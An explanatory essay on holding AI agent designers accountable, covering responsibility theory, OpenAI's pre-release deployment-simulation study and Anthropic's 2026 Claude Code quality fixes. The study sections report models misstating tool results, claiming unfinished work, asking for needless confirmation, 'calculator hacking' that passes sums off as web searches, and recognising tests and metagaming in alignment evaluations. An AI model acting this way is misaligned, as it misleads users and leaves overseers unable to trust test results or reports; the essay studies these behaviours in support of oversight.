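# Holding the designers of AI agents to account through testing, monitoring and audit trails

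## Who answers for an AI agent

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and takes a series of actions through tools, such as running code or sending requests, to reach a goal. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and operate other organisations' systems, often with little supervision. When an agent does damage, it is often unclear who should find out what happened and put it right.

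Proposals for holding the designers of AI agents to account rely mostly on three mechanisms. Designers can run an agent before release to look for unintended behaviour (pre-deployment testing) and watch complaints, ratings and activity afterwards (post-deployment monitoring). They can also keep an audit trail, a time-ordered record of the agent's instructions, inputs, actions and permissions that lets others reconstruct events. The concern behind these mechanisms predates the technology, as philosophers and social scientists have argued since the 1990s about who answers when a computer system does harm.

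### The model and the software around it

Most current agents run on a large language model, which takes instructions as text and produces text in return. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the model from the harness, which is the software that runs the model in a loop, and from the scaffold, which is further software that connects the model to particular tools and services. The loop makes the system an agent because it lets the model act, receive the outcome and try something else, instead of stopping after one reply.

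An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, compares the delivery date with the returns policy, refunds £40 through the payment system and emails the customer. The model's output determines each step. The software around the model supplies the written instructions (refund damaged goods within 30 days), the tools (order database, payment system, email) and the permissions (refunds of up to £100 without staff approval).

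Now suppose the agent pays out £4,000. The model may have given the amount in pence when the payment tool expects pounds, and the instructions may have left out the unit. The £100 limit may also have been written only in the instructions, whereas a check in the payment software would have blocked the transfer whatever the model produced. It is hard to attribute the error to the model alone or the software alone.

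*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, defines an agent's policy, the way it selects actions, by the model's learned parameters at time t (θ_t) and the scaffold at that time (Σ_t). This matters for accountability because either part can change after release, so a test result for one pairing of model and scaffold does not automatically hold for the next.

### The parties

The model developer trains the model. The product builder writes the instructions, connects the tools and sells the result as a refund agent. "Designer" covers either or both, and sometimes one company plays both roles. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, in this case the shop. The user is the customer who types the complaint. A third party is anyone else the agent affects, such as the recipient of a gift whose home address the agent emails to the wrong customer. Third parties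 are usually worst placed to complain, because they have no contract with anyone involved and may not know an agent exists.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides responsibility by a "downstream" principle, under which whoever receives an input is responsible for accepting it. The model only recommends an action, and the coordinating software determines whether it is carried out. The paper therefore gives that software the ultimate responsibility for protecting the user and remedying harm to third parties, while the user has the final responsibility for using the service at all. Software cannot make amends, so in practice the burden would fall on the product builder, or on the deployer where the deployer sets the permissions. This division may be too simple, because a product builder can block only the bad recommendations it knows to look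 for, and the model developer may know much more about which ones are likely.

### Three parts of accountability

Responsibility is broader than legal liability, though people often equate the two. It includes the duty to answer for what one has done, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out. The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum and to face the forum's questions and judgement, and it may also face sanctions. The forum may be the injured person, a regulator, a professional society or a journalist. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) builds its framework on this definition.

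Accountability for an AI agent means identifying who answers for it, getting an explanation from them, and imposing a consequence or having the harm repaired. Some of these can happen without the others. For example, the shop might recover the £4,000 without anyone learning why the agent paid it, or a designer might publish a frank technical account but compensate nobody.

An audit trail is mainly meant to trace an agent's action back to the person who authorised it, though it also supplies facts for explaining the action. Without a link to that person, it may be impossible to identify who is responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes agents that keep running after their owner dies, or whose controllers hide behind anonymous shell companies.

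Testing mainly supports explanation. To test an agent, a designer has to specify what it ought to do, and Cooper and colleagues argue that explicit expectations give other people a baseline for judging departures. Test results also show what the designer knew at release, and a designer who ran no tests has to explain why. Monitoring mainly supports repair, because people have to notice a harm before they can stop it or compensate for it. None of the three mechanisms imposes a consequence by itself. Only a forum with some power over the designer can do that, and its power usually comes from the law, a contract or the customer's freedom to leave.

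### Many hands

Thompson (2017) observes in *Designing Responsibility* that after an oil spill or a bank failure, people naturally look for an individual to blame. In complex organisations they often cannot find one. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this "problem of many hands" to computing. She argued that the most visible causes of a mishap often lie far from where people made the decisions that led to it.

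Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues set out four levels at which this happens. First, no one person at a company is responsible for every decision in developing its software. Second, separate groups of engineers write separate modules and add others from outside the company. Third, the finished system depends on other software systems, which may be unreliable. Fourth, the hardware can also be at fault, and it can be hard to tell its faults from faults in the code. The shop's £4,000 refund involves at least the second and third levels.

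Machine learning further complicates the question of who is responsible, because a product builder may start from a pre-trained model that many people built. An agent's instructions also come from several sources. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists the system prompt (the standing instructions), the user's prompt, the model's own generated text, and whatever emerges from tools, other agents and the environment. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing harm through pre-trained components as a technical challenge that people can address, and if they are right, better records should help.

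Nissenbaum named three other barriers to accountability. Developers treat bugs as a natural hazard that is nobody's fault. People blame the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. And software companies claim the rights of ownership while disclaiming liability in their terms of service. Testing can reinforce the excuse about bugs, because a measured failure rate is evidence of what the designers knew but also lets them describe failures as expected. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer whose evaluation predicts 94% accuracy. Once it is in use, the developers can respond to any misdiagnosis by saying that they expected some errors.

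### The responsibility gap

Nissenbaum's concern is that the people at fault are hard to find. Matthias made a stronger claim in *The responsibility gap* (2004), that when a machine learns, there may be nobody who is responsible. He argued that people are responsible for an outcome only if they have control over it, which requires that they know the relevant facts, can freely decide how to act, and can choose among suitable alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who runs it as specified has control and accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer.

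A learning machine upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that adjusts itself to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this behaviour, because the lift had changed its own parameters since installation. Such a lift performs well on average, but Matthias writes that this statistical fact is no guarantee against individual errors. Engineers cannot remove those errors, because the machine learns by trial and error. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept that no one can justly be held responsible for some harms.

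Unlike the lift, a refund agent today may run on a model that stays fixed for months, and its unexpected behaviour may come from what customers write and what its tools return. But Matthias's argument does not depend entirely on continued learning. Engineers cannot directly read what a neural network has learned, so they have to infer it from tests. Software agents also act out of their creators' sight, so a creator may discover a fault only much later.

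The main reply is that people who choose to release a system they cannot fully predict can answer for that choice. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers. He treats this as a separate issue and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that designers, manufacturers and regulators can be indirectly to blame for what an autonomous machine later does. Similarly, a drunk person who lacks control over their actions may still be to blame for them, because they had control earlier, while sober. If nobody failed at any stage, the harm was an accident for which nobody should be blamed. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks focus on the "control gap", the amount by which the control an agent actually exercises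 falls short of what morality requires. They hold that people have a duty to close such gaps until the remaining risk is acceptable.

Others question whether people must have control over a harm to be responsible for it. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, point out that parents, pet owners and factory owners already answer for damage they did not control. Producers do so partly because they expect to profit. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. A careful lorry driver who hits a child through bad luck still owes the family an account, though it may be short. By that standard, too many people are answerable for an accident with a self-driving vehicle: programmers, testers, compliance staff, interface designers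 and users.

These replies differ on what a careful designer owes after an unforeseeable failure. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would assign no blame, Marino and Tamburrini would still want rules for sharing out compensation, and Kiener would still demand an answer. They disagree less than it seems, because each reply concerns a different part of accountability. Matthias is still right that nobody may have been able to foresee the particular action. But evidence, much of it from testing, can at least partly settle whether the designer took a reasonable risk in releasing the agent.

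### The moral crumple zone

Blame for an automated system's failure sometimes falls on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the system's human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers reported human error. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout and misled them. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators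 later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the Volvo's own automatic braking was off whenever Uber's system drove. The driver may well have been inattentive, but research on aviation, which Elish also reviews, has found that people are bad at watching an automated system for long periods and then taking over in an emergency.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame went to its manufacturer rather than the technicians. By the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the software. How early an investigation happens may therefore matter as much as how thorough it is.

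Suppose the shop now requires an employee to approve every refund, and the employee clicks through 300 a day. An audit trail would then lead from the £4,000 payment to a named person, as intended, but that person would have had only seconds to catch a mistake built into the software. Medsker and Virmani, in a 2026 essay for AIhub, add that such workers also prevent most failures by quietly correcting them, and that people credit the AI for the resulting reliability. A designer who monitors only the failures that reach customers would miss those corrections.

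### What to ask of each case

Four questions help in judging any incident with an agent. What did the designer know before release, and what could a reasonable test have revealed? Who noticed the fault: the designer, the deployer, a user, or a stranger it harmed? What could investigators establish from the record, including who set the agent's permissions and who could have stopped it? Who answered for the incident, whether with an explanation, a repair or a penalty, and did that person or company have any real control over what went wrong?

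## Testing before release: OpenAI's attempt to forecast misbehaviour

Whether a designer took a reasonable risk in releasing an agent depends partly on what tests could have shown beforehand. Most tests are better at showing that a fault can occur than how often it will. In June 2026, OpenAI researchers published a method for estimating that frequency, called Deployment Simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They run an unreleased model on users' past conversations, count how often it misbehaves, and compare those counts with its behaviour after release. The comparison gives some idea of how well a developer with ample data and money can foresee its product's faults.

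### Why ordinary tests do not give a rate

Suppose the builder of a refund agent tests it on 500 awkward requests, such as a customer claiming twice for one kettle, and it mishandles 15 of them, a failure rate of 3%. The rate among the shop's real customers may be far lower, because most of them ask for ordinary things, or it may be higher, because customers do things the builder never thought of.

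Williams and colleagues give three reasons why ordinary tests are bad at predicting how often a model will misbehave. The tests cover too few of the ways people use a model. Testers also choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble, which helps them find severe failures but distorts the picture of normal use. And models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently.

One of OpenAI's own test sets, Challenging Prompts, failed to detect changes in how often its models produced extremist content. The set consists of real users' prompts that led earlier models to misbehave, and OpenAI uses it in launch decisions and in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all had no failures on extremist content in this set. In real traffic, the rate of such content rose with GPT-5.1, fell with GPT-5.2 and rose again with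 GPT-5.4, to 4.6 per 100,000 responses.

### How the simulation works

The method forecasts the behaviour of a candidate model, X, from conversations with a model already in use, Y. It has five steps.

1. The researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with Y and cut each one off after a message from the user. The text that remains is the prefix.
2. They give each prefix to X and generate the next response, in conditions as close to the real service as they can manage.
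3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each listed kind of misbehaviour, c, another model acts as a grader and labels every response according to fixed written instructions. The share of responses that it labels as misbehaviour, written r_c(X → Y), is the forecast of r_c(X), the rate after release.
5. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with X and compare the two rates.

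The builder of the refund agent could do much the same by having the new version answer last month's customer messages, counting the wrong refunds, and checking that count a month later.

Because the sample is random, the prompts reflect the mix of ordinary and strange requests in real use. Coverage depends mainly on how many conversations the researchers replay and whether the audit can detect a fault. Fixing the grader's instructions in advance prevents anyone from adjusting the definition of a fault until the forecast fits, but it does not correct the grader's mistakes. If a grader overlooks half of all false statements, it will probably do so both before and after release, and the forecast will look accurate even though the predicted and observed rates are both too low.

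The simulation also stops after one response. In real use, the customer's next message would depend on what X had just written. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were with the "Thinking" versions of these models, which generate reasoning text before they answer. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

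The study excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and traffic from other companies' software. The last exclusion matters for accountability because companies that build products on a model usually reach it through such software. A shop's refund agent running on GPT-5.4 would fall outside the study.

The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content that OpenAI does not allow, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine concern what the researchers call misalignment, such as the model inventing facts or claiming to have finished work it has not done.

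The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they filed predictions in a public registry on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and filed revised predictions on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. During the analysis, they found two errors in their figures, both of which had favoured their own method, and they report the corrected results.

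OpenAI compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first converts a model's score on Challenging Prompts into an expected real-world rate of misbehaviour, using the relation between the two for earlier models. The second assumes that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model.

### How accurate the forecasts were

A designer may first want to know whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared how well the simulation and Challenging Prompts predicted this for nine categories of disallowed content across three releases. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremist content, where no model failed on any of the prompts, so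 the results could not show a direction.

Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times. That comparison may be the better guide for a release decision, because nobody knows in advance which rates will change by a factor of 1.5.

The simulation also gives actual rates. Seven of the 20 categories show how much its accuracy varied. The figures are incidents per 100,000 responses.

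| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

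The simulation's forecast for misstated tool results came within 5% of the actual rate, even though that rate had tripled. For harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, the forecast rates were lower than GPT-5.2's, but the actual rates were higher.

According to OpenAI's research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast across the releases was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Forecast and actual rates also correlated strongly (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale), probably in part because certain faults are always much more common than others, a pattern that any forecast based on past data would capture.

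The simulation showed no overall gain in the more demanding comparison, against a forecast that rates would stay the same. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). If the two forecasts were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three. Against Challenging Prompts, the simulation predicted the rate more accurately in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat that result as confirmation because they corrected the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

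Williams and colleagues say the simulation brought no overall gain partly because the two models were similar. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so assuming no change was hard to improve on. The simulation was closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This supports using the method to look for large changes, but a designer would still have trouble telling a real change from an error in the simulation.

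Even an inaccurate forecast can help others hold a designer to account if the designer publishes it. A designer that forecast 1.7 incidents per 100,000 cannot easily dismiss a rate of 35.2 as expected error, which is the excuse that worried Cooper and colleagues.

### Calculator hacking

Those two figures are for calculator hacking, the behaviour with the largest error among the GPT-5.4 forecasts. A model doing this uses its web browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. A user might then believe that an answer came from the web when the model had only done a sum. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its designers intended.

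The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that release, their automated audit detected it, so the method would have caught it before GPT-5.1 reached the public. They knew of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic across these releases. Williams and colleagues call the detection limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity, because it involves only one, fairly common behaviour. An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new.

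Even after OpenAI had found a fault, its frequency was hard to predict. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI forecast 17 cases per million responses, but the actual rate was 352, about 21 times the forecast. Assuming the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have given a closer forecast of 110.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations using GPT-5.4. The model and the prefixes were now the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the largest errors came from there. The researchers calculate that with a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference between their sampling software and the software behind the real service, which they have since addressed. If they are right, later forecasts should be much better, but only another comparison with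 real traffic can confirm this.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its designer will have good test results on record even though the model behaves badly in use.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed complete transcripts to a separate instance of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They searched the model's reasoning text for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its designers intend. They also searched for any reasoning about how the model was being overseen, which they call metagaming.

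When asked, the model classified 98.9 to 100% of transcripts in each group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. Its clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In some of the mislabelled real conversations, users were informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

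Metagaming showed a similar pattern. It appeared in 62 to 76% of transcripts from the two groups of alignment tests, which try to draw a model into scheming or cheating, but in only 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones. Replaying real conversations therefore seems to remove most of the clues that the model is being tested, at least for GPT-5.2.

Newer models may be harder to test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, describes a pre-release test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of runs, whether it was being evaluated.

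A model can recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. The effect of this awareness on behaviour is harder to measure than the awareness itself, and developers publish less about it. Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2 measures the model's awareness of tests, but cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the report gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, that awareness changes the model's behaviour.

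To estimate the effect, Williams and colleagues had a model read GPT-5.2's reasoning and actions and rate, from 0 to 100, how much metagaming had influenced its decisions. The average rating was 50.5 for the scheming tests and 72.7 for the cheating tests, against 0.08 in real conversations. These ratings are one model's judgements of another's reasoning text. A stronger test would remove the clues from the same task and see whether the behaviour changed.

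### Testing an agent whose tools change the world

Researchers need little more than the text so far to replay a chat, but an agent's next step also depends on what its tools return. Suppose the refund agent's builder replays last month's request about the broken kettle. The order database now shows that the customer has been refunded, so the new version isn't tested under the same conditions as the old one. If the payment tool is live, the test might also send the customer another £40.

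This is a general problem with agents. A single coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites, and it may be impossible to recreate all those systems as they were at the time. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues tried simulating the tools with a language model. Whenever the agent made a tool call, this model generated a result that the real tool might have returned. They used this method to replay about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. The agent in the original sessions was GPT-5.4. In the replay, GPT-5.5 was the agent and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

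The simulator had four sources of information. It could consult the original session, so a call identical to one made there received the same result. It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run many commands instead of simulating their output. It could look up examples of how tools had responded in other sessions. It could read from network services but not change anything on them.

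To measure realism, OpenAI gave a model based on GPT-5.4 pairs of sessions with the same beginning, one with a real ending and the other with a simulated ending, and asked it to pick the real session. Without the extra information, it picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A realistic result can still be wrong. If the agent runs a program's tests, "all tests passed" looks plausible whether or not the program works, and the agent's next step may depend on whether it does. A more direct check is to replay GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 and compare the rates of misbehaviour in the replays and the original sessions. OpenAI says the rates are only just within the margins of error.

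The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Williams and colleagues do not compare that prediction with what GPT-5.5 did afterwards, so the evidence that this method can forecast behaviour is weaker for agents than for chat. The experiment also used only sessions for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code, which a product builder will seldom have when its agent works inside customers' private systems.

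### The arithmetic of rare faults

Even perfectly realistic tests leave room for rare faults. Let p be the chance that an agent fails at a task, and suppose that each test is independent of the others. The chance of n tests in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

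(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 10,000 such tests, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, so an agent that performs a million tasks a day could fail 300 times a day. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the tests cannot establish that. To bring the bound down to 1 in 100,000, the designer needs about 300,000 tests without a failure, and that bound still allows the same agent ten failures a day.

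The bound depends on assumptions that real tests often violate. If the 10,000 tests consist of 100 requests, each reworded 100 times, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, and the bound rises to 3%. If the grader detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. The tests must also resemble real use. Anthropic's tests missed the faults in its coding agent, Claude Code, that customers complained about in 2026.

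Detecting unknown kinds of misbehaviour takes even larger samples. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit will notice a new kind only if it appears at least ten times, and they allow for up to ten new kinds at once. With about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, they could therefore rule out only new kinds more common than about 2.9 per 100,000. If the graders already looked for a kind of misbehaviour and never found it, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 0.4 per 100,000 from the same sample.

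OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at a failure rate of about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The same failure would occur roughly every ten days in a service that handles a million conversations a day.

Designers can measure lower failure rates by testing risky cases more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance. Suppose one refund request in 1,000 is for more than £1,000, and the designer worries mainly about those. The designer can run 10,000 tests on large refunds alone. If all succeed, the failure rate among large refunds is at most about 3 in 10,000, so large refunds that go wrong make up at most about 3 in 10 million of all requests. Williams and colleagues suggest a version of this approach for future work.

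The method helps only with dangers that the designer has already thought of. It also fails if a new model has abilities that people never called on in the old conversations. OpenAI therefore continues to use adversarial tests and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model fail.

One disastrous refund therefore does not prove that the builder tested too little, because even a very large number of tests may have had no realistic chance of revealing that failure. The builder can still account for its work by reporting how many tests it ran, how closely they resembled real use, what failure rate they could rule out, and what it did to limit the damage from failures that testing could not exclude.

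### What outsiders can check

Nearly all the evidence for Deployment Simulation comes from OpenAI, and outsiders cannot repeat the main study because it used private conversations. The researchers therefore also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors received free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to have their chats released.

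Forecasts for the GPT-5 models based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Williams and colleagues also withheld the models' reasoning text from the grader, since outsiders usually cannot see it. The average error for misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

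The results were much worse for the kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents. In a companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, two of the same researchers, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), identified six such categories, including false claims about tools and about completed work. By their raw measure, errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. This is unsurprising, because WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools. Even so, WildChat reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one. An outside auditor might therefore catch some faults of this kind but be unable to estimate reliably how common they are.

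Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, which no company could do with private data alone. GPT-5.4 judged the responses, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may have favoured OpenAI's models, though a second OpenAI judge produced almost the same ranking.

Outsiders can otherwise read what designers choose to publish, which for most agents is very little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact (eight for each agent), 135 were empty.

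Only four agents had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy in the AI Agent Index, only these four disclose any safety tests of the agent as a whole. Staufer and colleagues argue that safety depends on an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as on its model. If a product builder relies on the model developer's tests, those tests may not have included the tools that the builder added.

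These figures describe what companies disclosed about testing, and some may have run thorough tests and kept the results private. Staufer and colleagues used public information and letters from developers, and did not test the agents themselves. All the companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

When developers do mention a test, they may leave out the details readers need to judge it. HubSpot, which sells software for building business agents, reports that a security firm tried to break into its Breeze Agents, but Staufer and colleagues found neither the test's method nor its results.

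## Customer feedback after release: the Claude Code complaints of 2026

Customers may be the first to notice some faults that a designer's tests miss. This happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads, writes and runs code in a developer's computing environment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported that many heavy users found the agent ignoring instructions, taking poor shortcuts and making more mistakes on complex work. Anthropic develops both the model and the product, so it could not pass the complaints on to another company.

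In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes it had made, all of which it had reversed or fixed by 20 April. The changes were in the software around the model and did not affect companies that used the model directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API). A test of the model alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

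### Less effort by default

Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how much work the model does on a request, including how many files it reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user (Hallie, 2026, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*). When Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model in Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high. Some users then complained that the model reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium.

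Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks and much faster replies, but the company misjudged how much customers would mind the loss of quality.

Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to see and change, but most users stayed on medium. After more complaints, it restored the high default on 7 April and called the switch to medium "the wrong tradeoff". Customer feedback had prompted both the switch and its reversal, probably because satisfied users seldom write in to defend the current settings.

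Anthropic and its customers disagreed about how open the company had been. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, told critics in a thread on the forum Hacker News, *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, that a dialog box had announced the new default and let users opt out. Many users disputed this, according to Nolan, and people with Pro subscriptions could not change the default in the desktop app. Some suspected that Anthropic was saving scarce computing power. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that the company denied this. Complaints can be evidence that a product has got worse, but they are poor evidence of why its designer changed it.

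Medium effort can be a suitable choice. It is the default for Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, which at that setting matched or beat Opus 5 at high effort in Anthropic's coding tests, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5*.

### A bug that discarded earlier reasoning

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so Claude Code sends it the conversation so far each time, including the model's earlier reasoning, which records why the agent made each edit. To save time and money, Anthropic's servers cache a processed copy of the conversation and delete it after a period of inactivity. The next request then costs more because the servers have to process the conversation again.

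On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to make it cheaper to resume a Claude Code session after a break of more than an hour. Claude Code would remove the old reasoning once, making the first request smaller. Because of a programming error, it kept removing all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step was removed.

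Suppose a developer asks the agent to repair a payment program. The agent notes in its reasoning that one file must not change because another team's software depends on it. After a lunch break, the developer asks for the next repair. The agent's edits are still in the conversation, but its note about the file is gone, so it may now change the file.

Users reported that Claude Code forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Some also reached their usage limits faster than before. Anthropic believes the same bug caused this, because the shortened conversations no longer matched the cached copies and the servers had to process them again.

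The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews, tests of its parts and of the whole program, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It caused problems only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which testers rarely create. An unrelated internal experiment also made the bug hard to reproduce, as did an unrelated change to how reasoning was displayed, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic's engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they released a fix on 10 April.

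They later reran their automated code reviewer on the faulty change. With access to the related code, the newer Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. A test on one known bug gives little idea of how many other bugs the reviewer would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

### An instruction to write less

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. While preparing its release, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Staff tested the line for several weeks and found no decline in the evaluations they ran. Anthropic released the new prompt with the model on 16 April.

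By then the company was already investigating the earlier complaints. As part of that work, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and measured the effect with a broader set of evaluations. In one evaluation, the instruction lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April. The company says the line hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the prompt, but does not link particular complaints to it.

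Small drops are hard to find even with the right test. Suppose an agent completes 70% of a set of coding tasks, and a new instruction lowers its true success rate to 67%. If engineers run n separate tasks on each version, the standard error of the difference (its typical chance variation) is about √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / n). For the drop of three percentage points to be twice the standard error, n must be nearly 1,900. Running the same tasks on both versions reduces the number needed, but engineers could still easily miss the drop with a few hundred tasks.

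Anthropic credits its users with the discovery, writing that people who used the product's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems". Users helped indirectly with the third change, by prompting the investigation in which a better test revealed the fault.

Willison (2026), an independent developer, concluded in a blog post about Anthropic's explanation that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems". Anthropic also reset every subscriber's usage limits. This restored some of the service subscribers had paid for but did not make up for the time they had spent correcting bad code.

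### What one customer's records could show

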